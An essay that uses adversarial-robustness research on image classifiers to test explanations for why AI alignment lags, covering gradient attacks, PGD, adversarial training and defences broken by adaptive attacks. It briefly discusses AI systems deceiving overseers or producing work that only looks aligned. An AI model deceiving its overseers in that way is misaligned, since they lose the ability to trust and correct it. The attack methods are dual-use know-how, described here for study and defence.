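# Adversarial robustness research as a test of why alignment research lags

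## The question and the two explanations

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2013, mostly with image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "horse" or "lorry". They have written thousands of papers, but their best results have improved slowly.

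Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, while capabilities research aims to make those systems able to do more. Many researchers think alignment advances more slowly than capabilities, but they disagree about why. Some blame a shortage of money, staff and computing (the resource explanation). Others blame the difficulty of telling whether a piece of alignment research has succeeded (the verifiability explanation). Adversarial robustness is a useful case because both explanations apply to it less strongly. Many people worked on it, and a small experiment can show that a proposed defence fails.

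### What it means to say that alignment lags

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that the company has no plan yet to align a superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) and is "not clearly on track to". In an interview summarised in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

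The worry is older than these statements. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, questioned about 125 alignment researchers and found that they generally did not believe the field was on track. (Nearly all of them had answered a post on the forum LessWrong, so this is a sample of people who chose to reply.)

Not everybody agrees. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Jan Leike, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

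The word "slower" is also a problem. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that there is no common scale for comparing the two speeds. For Griffin, the important question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. On this reading, alignment "lags" if the solution is due to arrive after the systems that need it, even if the field is making respectable progress.

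### Too few people, too little money

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, quantified the resource explanation. He compared an existing estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall, a ratio of roughly one to 300. He based the larger figure on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. At OpenAI, he counted about 7 people on the scalable alignment team in a company of about 400.

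He argued that an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4, so the effort's failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that alignment is unsolvable. He wanted billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers in the world, and he expected them to make progress because he considered alignment an ordinary machine-learning problem on which people can run experiments.

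The ratio is out of date, and it was always crude. His figure of 100,000 covers everyone in machine learning, which must include most of the academics who study adversarial examples. One could just as well count them on the safety side.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counts about 600 technical staff, with growth of 21% a year. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300. The new count is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of judgement. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between editions, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese did not recount capabilities researchers, so there is no proper update to Aschenbrenner's ratio.

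A count of staff at the companies supports the same conclusion. For a March 2026 column, the journalist Parmy Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one. The 11,000 include employees of every kind, so this is not a ratio of researchers either. Olson also recalls that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research under its Superalignment team, which was disbanded within a year.

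Few people would dispute that alignment gets less of everything. The contested part is the causal claim, that more would bring the solution nearer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, holds a version of it: risk from misaligned AI is "very elastic to how much people try", in words that Transformer quotes. (He means political effort as well as research.)

### Results that nobody can check

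Money helps only if somebody can tell which of the resulting work is good. Sceptics of very large grants for alignment often compare it with cancer research. They argue that much of the money for cancer research may be wasted, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no similar test. On this view, very large grants would mostly fund work that only resembles alignment research, and the people doing that work would soon set the field's standards. One reply is that machine learning is also huge and largely publicly funded, and still makes good progress. But machine learning has experiments that show which methods work, and the sceptics' argument is that alignment lacks them.

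Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives a short version of the verifiability explanation. If each generation of AI systems builds and aligns the next, he expects that some generation will be able to build its successor but not align it, because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities. One could test whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars. The test would work even if the system cheated, because cheating on that scale takes enormous ability. Testing whether the system is aligned requires telling whether it is deceiving its overseers, which gets harder as it gets smarter.

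Gao then qualifies this contrast. He says that developers game capability benchmarks all the time, and that nobody believes a model that passes every doctoral-level test is as good as a person with a doctorate. He concludes that capabilities are easy to measure in the extreme case, but not necessarily from one model to the next. He also suggests that resources could make up for poor checks if researchers aimed for a property that is stricter than alignment but easier to verify, and put in the extra effort it requires.

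In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the cryptographer Wei Dai attributes the difference to what he calls the outermost feedback loop. He writes that revenue, or later the world's output of chips and electricity, eventually shows whether capabilities research has worked, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. He adds that people can try again after a failure in capabilities research but may not be able to after a failure of alignment. Dai thinks capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research as a matter of logic, regardless of spending.

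Griffin develops the point about failure by arguing that feedback on research often involves a trade-off between directness and safety. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill the patient, while a test in a petri dish is harmless but may mislead. The trade-off is milder for economically useful AI, because a developer can train a system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, then to raise the value of a whole company, and survive mistakes at every stage. For alignment, the direct experiment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe what happens. The safe substitutes are poor, since a system that learns to produce what "looks like good alignment research to human evaluators" may have learned only that. Griffin's obstacle differs from Gao's in that the direct experiment might give a perfectly clear result and still be useless because of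 the harm involved in getting it.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic, partly because the same evaluation problems come up in capabilities research and other sciences. He thinks much alignment research is comparable to biology or computer science, where researchers have a decent record of judging one another's work. But he expects serious trouble evaluating what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. If he is right, the verifiability explanation fits some parts of alignment research well and others hardly at all.

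Gao, Dai and Griffin write mainly about research that AI systems will do. Applying their argument to human researchers, and to the past, is a natural extension of it. The same is true of the more optimistic half of the case, which Wei makes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that neural networks learn most where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, and that digital fields have advanced faster than physical ones because they allow fast iteration. If that also holds for communities of people, a safety problem with a good test should see progress.

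### One altered photograph

Adversarial robustness has such a test, and one picture is enough to explain it. A computer stores a colour photograph of a horse, 32 pixels by 32, as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A classifier labels the photograph "horse". Somebody then makes small changes to the numbers throughout the picture, adding 5 to one, subtracting 8 from the next, and so on. A person still sees a horse, perhaps a slightly grainy one, but the classifier now labels it "frog".

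The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, here 8 steps on every number. Researchers write this as 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, both with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker must keep $|x'_i - x_i| \le 8/255$ for each of the 3,072 positions $i$.

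The budget is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. In this example the attacker may adjust every pixel a little but may not rotate the picture or paste a sticker on the horse. The strongest attacker commonly assumed has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights, the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each of the image's 3,072 numbers to push the classifier towards a mistake, and how much each nudge will help. An attack by someone with this access is called a white-box attack.

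In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 9,400 of 10,000 unaltered test photographs, so its clean accuracy is 94%. After an attacker alters every photograph within the budget, the classifier still labels 5,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. An undefended classifier can have the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy close to zero.

The second figure, the measured 50%, is an upper limit. A photograph should count as robust only if its label survives every permitted change. With 17 possible values for each number (8 steps down to 8 steps up), that allows as many as $17^{3072}$ pictures, about $10^{3780}$, and no attacker can try them all. If somebody else finds a better attack and only 1,000 photographs survive it, the claim of 50% is false, and anyone who has the model can rerun the attack to confirm this. If nobody finds a better attack, the claim may be true, or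 the attackers may have missed one. The check is therefore one-sided, because it can prove a claim false but cannot prove it true. Alignment researchers are familiar with this pattern. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay remarks that when an AI reviewer says something is missing from a paper, he can usually confirm it, but when the reviewer finds nothing missing, he cannot confirm that the paper is complete.

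But the check is quick, and it is safe in Griffin's sense because nobody is harmed when a classifier mistakes a horse for a frog. Researchers can run the direct experiment thousands of times a day.

### Why a funded and checkable field is informative

| | Results easy to check | Results hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many resources | Most capabilities research; adversarial robustness of image classifiers | Alignment research as it would be if governments poured in money and changed nothing else |
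| Few resources | Small safety projects with measurable outcomes | Most research on aligning systems more capable than people |

Work on "model organisms" is an example of a small project with measurable outcomes. Researchers deliberately produce misaligned behaviour in a model under toy conditions and see which remedies remove it. The table is coarse, since adversarial robustness never had the budgets of capabilities research, and "easy to check" has to be read with the one-sidedness in mind.

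Research on aligning systems more capable than people has few resources, and its results are hard to check. Both explanations predict slow progress there, so slow progress alone is not evidence for one over the other. Comparing them requires a field that lacks at least one of these handicaps, and adversarial robustness research more or less lacks both.

If the resource explanation is sufficient alone, a safety problem that attracts enough people, money and computing should advance at about the pace of machine learning generally, and its results should improve after more researchers arrive or bigger computers come into use. If the verifiability explanation is sufficient alone, a safety problem with a trusted test that is easy to run should advance at that pace too. Researchers working on that problem should also reject bad ideas soon after publication and accumulate good ones.

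Both explanations therefore predict fast progress in adversarial robustness. Fast progress would have been consistent with both and given no reason to prefer either. Slow progress would be evidence against each as a complete explanation, though both could still be part of one. The strength of that evidence depends on how slow progress was and what it is compared with.

A third possibility, the difficulty explanation, is that some problems take a long time to solve no matter how well funded they are or how easy the results are to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question and illustrates it with a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows a range of difficulty levels.

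## Adversarial examples and the first attacks, 2013 to 2017

People were fooling machine-learning classifiers well before anyone tried it with photographs. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004 and complain that many papers date it from 2014. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues studied how to get email past spam filters, and Lowd and Meek did so soon afterwards. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word in a message a weight and blocked the message if the total was too high. A spammer could get through by misspelling a few incriminating words and adding a few innocent ones, while keeping the message readable to people.

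In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues turned the trick into a general method, which they describe in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017, the year the paper went online). The attacker starts with a malicious file, computes the gradient of the classifier's score, changes the file a little in the direction that makes it score as more legitimate, and repeats. If the altered file strays further from the original than a set limit, the attacker pulls it back to the limit. The method works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input, including neural networks. In their tests it easily defeated detectors of malicious PDF files, even though an attacker can only add material to a PDF.

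Most of the methods existed before researchers applied them to photographs. That work attracted far more attention than earlier work because the changes to the images were invisible and the classifiers were the best available.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that makes a neural network give it a particular wrong label. They wrote the search as

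$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the change. $f$ is the classifier and $l$ is the wrong label. The size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition keeps every number between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they found approximate solutions with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. (Most later work turns the question round: it fixes a perturbation budget and looks for the most damaging change within it.)

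The search succeeded on every network and picture they tried. One network was AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time. Another had about a billion adjustable numbers and had learned from some ten million YouTube images. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs in ways that are hard to see, and AlexNet labeled all of them "ostrich".

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right after so much random noise was added that they were hardly readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero.

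The researchers had expected each network's weak points to be accidents of its own training. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26% of the time, but fooled a network trained on the other half only 6% of the time. Noise of the same size caused errors in 2 to 3% of cases. When they magnified the changes by more than half, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused errors in under 3% of cases. They called adversarial examples "somewhat universal". That description seems generous for the unmagnified changes when the networks shared no training data, but the magnified result is hard to attribute to chance.

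"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) did not claim to explain the cause of adversarial examples. It guessed that they are too rare to meet by accident but lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as the rational numbers are rare among the reals but lie close to every real number.

### Many small changes that add up

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which anyone can check with a calculator. Take a linear classifier that decides whether a picture shows a horse. It multiplies each of the picture's $n$ numbers by a weight and adds up the products:

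$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A positive score $s$ means "horse". An attacker who may change each number by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score most by subtracting $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adding $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Each of the $n$ changes then lowers the score, and the total drop is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.

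The horse photograph has $n = 3{,}072$ numbers. Let the average weight be 0.01 and the budget 8/255, or about 0.031. Each change then moves the score by about 0.0003, which is negligible, and moves the brightness by an amount that nobody would notice in a single pixel. Together they move the score by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$$

How much a change of 0.96 matters depends on how the classifier uses its score. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a picture with a score of 0.5 has a 62% probability of being a horse. The attack lowers the score to about −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the label flips.

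The same arithmetic explains why random noise does so little harm. If the attacker chose the 3,072 signs at random, most of the changes would cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth of the shift the attack causes. The attack is strong because of its direction, which a random change almost never matches. The gap widens with the size of the picture, because the coordinated shift grows in proportion to $n$ while the random one grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

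Goodfellow and his co-authors checked this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99% after the attack, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range. (That is a large budget, but the digits are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely out of nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that an attack designed for linear models would also work on deep ones. In their tests, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Another misclassified 87% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Combining twelve separately trained networks hardly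 helped, since an attack aimed at all twelve still caused errors on 91% of digits. The researchers concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". Others later proposed rival theories, but if this one is even partly right, the weakness comes from the same property that made deep learning practical.

### Moving the picture instead of the weights

Training a classifier and attacking it are nearly the same computation, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. Both start from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, where $\theta$ is all the weights, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is the correct label. If the picture shows a horse and the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 99%, the loss is close to zero, and it grows as that probability falls.

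A training step holds the picture fixed and moves the weights so as to lower the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. Repeating these steps over many pictures produces a working classifier.

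An attack holds the weights fixed and moves the picture so as to raise the loss. It needs $\nabla_x L$, the gradient with respect to the picture's 3,072 numbers. The standard training software can compute this too, at about the same cost. The one-step attack from 2014, the fast gradient sign method, is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked picture and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1. It discards the sizes because the budget limits each number separately, so the attacker may as well use the whole allowance everywhere. For a linear classifier this is exactly the attack in the worked example, and no better one exists within the budget. In a 2017 talk, Goodfellow (2017), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, summed up the contribution as a "cheap, closed form attack",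 meaning that one formula replaces the long search of 2013.

For a deep network one step is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal S$ contains the permitted changes, so $x+\mathcal S$ contains every picture the attacker may reach from $x$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

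Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. The value can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient stays positive, the attack moves the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection returns the next attempt, 130, to 128. If the gradient changes sign because other pixels have changed, the attack lowers the value again. The one-step attack would move the value straight to 128, with no later step to correct it. In practice, an attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget and may repeat the procedure from several starting points.

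### Training on attacked pictures

The obvious remedy is to train the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Szegedy and his co-authors tried this in 2013, but their search for attacks was too slow to run during training on any scale. The one-step attack was fast enough. After training on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, the 2014 team's network misclassified 17.9% of attacked digits, down from 89.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate on attacked digits at 86% or more.

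The 17.9% came from the one-step attack that the network had trained on. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later found that networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD at larger budgets. One step produces such a narrow range of attacked pictures that a network can learn to recognise them.

They proposed to begin with a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve:

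$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker picks the permitted change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}$ averages that worst loss over $\mathcal D$, the distribution of pictures the classifier will be given. The defender chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize this average. If a network brought the worst loss close to zero on every picture, no attack limited to permitted changes would succeed, including attacks that nobody had invented yet.

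Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD approximates it. At each training step, the program runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. When an image reappears, the program attacks it again because the weights have changed since the last attack.

PGD is a reliable test of robustness only if it gets near the true maximum of the loss. The loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs a low one would make a network look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. It reached many different peaks, but they were of nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that a much higher peak might exist where gradients do not lead.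 Their evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it covers only the peaks that PGD can reach.

The method takes much more computation than ordinary training, which needs one gradient computation per picture at each step. The seven-step attack they used on CIFAR-10 adds seven more, so each training step takes about eight times as much computation. Computing gradients takes up most of the time in training, so a run that used to last a day would last about a week. The networks also have to be larger. When they trained small networks against PGD, some learned only to assign the same label to every picture. Their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as the standard version.

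The network trained with a budget of 8/255 classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. It got 56.1% right under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. People usually quote the last figure as its robust accuracy. Accuracy fell as the attacks became more thorough, as expected, because each measurement is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was much higher, at 89.3% under the strongest attack with a budget of 0.3, but MNIST is an easy case because nearly every pixel is close to black or white.

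Four years after the discovery of adversarial examples, the best-known defence still failed on more than half of the images in a set of small photographs with ten possible labels. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by eight percentage points.

### What researchers expected

No leading researcher seems to have published a prediction of when the problem would be solved, but several indicated how hard they thought it was. Goodfellow (2016) ended a set of lecture slides by observing that "attacking is easy" and "defending is difficult". In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that nobody yet knew whether defence was hopeless in theory or whether an optimal strategy would give defenders the advantage, as they have in cryptography.

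Nine days later the same two helped write a more hopeful post for OpenAI. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommended the subject as a concrete safety problem that "can be addressed in the short term", though difficult enough to need a serious research effort. "Addressed" may have meant only that people could start work on it. But the post was also meant to recruit researchers, and it presented adversarial examples as a more tractable safety problem than controlling systems much more intelligent than people.

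Mądry and his co-authors were the most optimistic, writing in June 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". They called their own CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory", but they believed that larger networks and more work in the same direction would lead to robust ones. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that people concerned with AI safety often made a similar assumption, that the problem would be solved naturally. It was written six years later and may overstate how common that belief was, because people who turned out to be wrong are easier to remember.

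The clearest disagreement about whether more resources could solve the problem, the question that separates the resource explanation from the difficulty explanation, is a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of advanced AI, predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI, networks trained by gradient descent would still contain "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. He would have given Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow had said he could use it, but he did not think any feasible amount of extra computing would be enough. Paul Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably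 work.

### Why failure is cheap to demonstrate

Developers can train a neural network because its loss has a gradient, and anyone with the weights can use the gradient of that loss to attack the network. A developer cannot easily remove the gradient to prevent attacks, because training depends on it.

An attacker has more guidance in fooling a classifier than a tester has in finding a bug in a compiled program, such as a PDF reader that crashes on certain files. The attacker can calculate, for every number in the picture at once, whether raising it slightly would bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The PDF reader either crashes or doesn't, and a file that differs by one byte from one that crashes it may open normally. Automated testing tools can try millions of files and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code, which gives the tester some guidance, but the tester still can't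 tell whether raising a given byte by one would bring the program slightly closer to a crash.

Attacking a model takes far less computation than training it to resist attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Attacking every test picture with twenty-step PGD takes 200,000 gradient computations. Training against a seven-step attack for 100 passes through the training set takes 40 million, two hundred times as many. A sceptical reader with one graphics card can therefore test a defence that took its inventors weeks to train, if they release the weights.

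Hiding the gradient gives little protection. Goodfellow and Papernot imagine a classifier that reports only its top label, "airplane", and no probabilities. A tiny change to the picture now leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute network, use its gradients to make pictures that fool it, and try them on the original, where they very often work too. Bugs in ordinary software are much less transferable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that two hastily written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

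An attack that takes little compute is still only a test. In a second post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) point out that engineers of reliable systems normally use verification as well as testing, and they attribute the weakness of existing defences to the lack of verification. Some of the earliest defences had passed their inventors' tests partly because they accidentally hid the gradient.

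## Defences published and broken, 2017 to 2024

By early 2017 several research groups had stopped trying to label attacked pictures correctly and were trying to detect them instead. A detector works alongside a classifier and rejects any picture that looks altered. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (May 2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them and defeated all ten.

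### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know about them and used a strong iterative attack on the classifier. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported. One of them, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of pictures altered by simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of unaltered pictures.

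In the next test, the attacker had each detector's weights and followed the gradient of a loss function chosen to be low only when the classifier was wrong and the detector raised no alarm. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the photographs remained invisible in every case.

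One defence failed because it relied on a real but misleading pattern in the data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that attacked MNIST digits differ statistically from ordinary ones, but the difference came from the edges of the pictures. The digits sit in the middle of a frame whose border pixels are almost always exactly black, and a typical attack changes those pixels slightly. An attacker who leaves the border alone removes most of the evidence. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no black border.

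The detector that was hardest to defeat ran the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They found that their loss function guided the optimiser poorly, replaced it with one that averaged over many fixed selections of units, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though people still could not see them, and Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a detector that mostly worked, because a badly designed attack can produce the same high detection rate as a good defence.

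Five of the seven papers had gone online between February and April 2017, only one to three months before Carlini and Wagner refuted them. The refutations would have come sooner if the code had been available, but code for seven of the ten detectors was not released, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors. A month after these refutations, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested combinations of several weak defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found them not much harder to beat than the individual defences.

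### How a defence hides the gradient

If a defence makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial images, gradient attacks fail and the measured robust accuracy is high. But Goodfellow and Papernot had warned in 2017 that hiding the gradient does not remove those images.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that hiding the gradient had become the most common way for a defence to look effective. They examined defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They included every defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the remaining nine hid the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Their paper went online in February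 2018, before the conference met.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row the same, so the network's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD (projected gradient descent, the standard iterative attack) therefore has no direction to follow. But changing 0.69 to 0.71 crosses a threshold and flips a digit. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, more than half of all values are close enough to a threshold for this, assuming they are spread evenly, so the attacker still has plenty of room to do damage even though PGD cannot find the direction.

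To recover the directions, Athalye and his co-authors ran the real encoding when they computed the network's answer, but pretended when they computed the gradient that a smooth ramp had taken its place. Many defences allow an even simpler version of this trick. Suppose that $g$ is a step that cleans up the picture before the classifier $f$ sees it. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can use

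$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker cleans the current picture $\hat x$, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the cleaned picture, and applies it to $\hat x$ as if the cleaning step did not exist. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps, but the errors are small enough that it usually succeeds.

Other defences relied on chance. One of them resized each picture at random and padded it with a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. Its inventors considered an attack that would allow for a large number of random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. The remedy was to average. If $t$ is the random transformation, then

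$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

so the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean. For another randomised defence, ten draws per step were enough.

A long computation can also hide the gradient. PixelDefend used a generative model, a network that has learned what typical pictures look like, to rebuild each photograph before classification. A gradient passing back through so many steps tends to become extremely small or extremely large. Attackers again got around the defence by computing the gradient as if the rebuilding had not happened.

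| Defence at ICLR 2018 | Pictures | Robust accuracy its inventors reported | Robust accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
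| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

ImageNet has many more photographs, bigger pictures and more classes, so its rows are not comparable with the others. The second row is the most discouraging. Adversarial training alone (training on freshly attacked pictures) kept accuracy at about 47% in the same tests. Adding thermometer encoding lowered it, because the encoding had badly weakened the attack that the network trained against.

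Two of the nine claims held up. One was for the adversarial training of Mądry and his co-authors. The other was for a variant whose developers had tested it properly and claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

An evaluator can often spot a hidden gradient without understanding the defence, because certain results are impossible unless the attack is malfunctioning. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. An attacker who has the model's weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, since both can use the same methods. Random guessing, even with 100,000 tries, should not find altered pictures that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to each pixel should raise the success rate, since the attacker can still use every picture allowed under the smaller limit. If each pixel can change by half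 the brightness range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who had the network's weights, but only 67% against images altered to fool a different network. The weaker attack was more successful, a sign that the 80% figure overstated the defence's robustness.

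### Guidelines, and thirteen more defences

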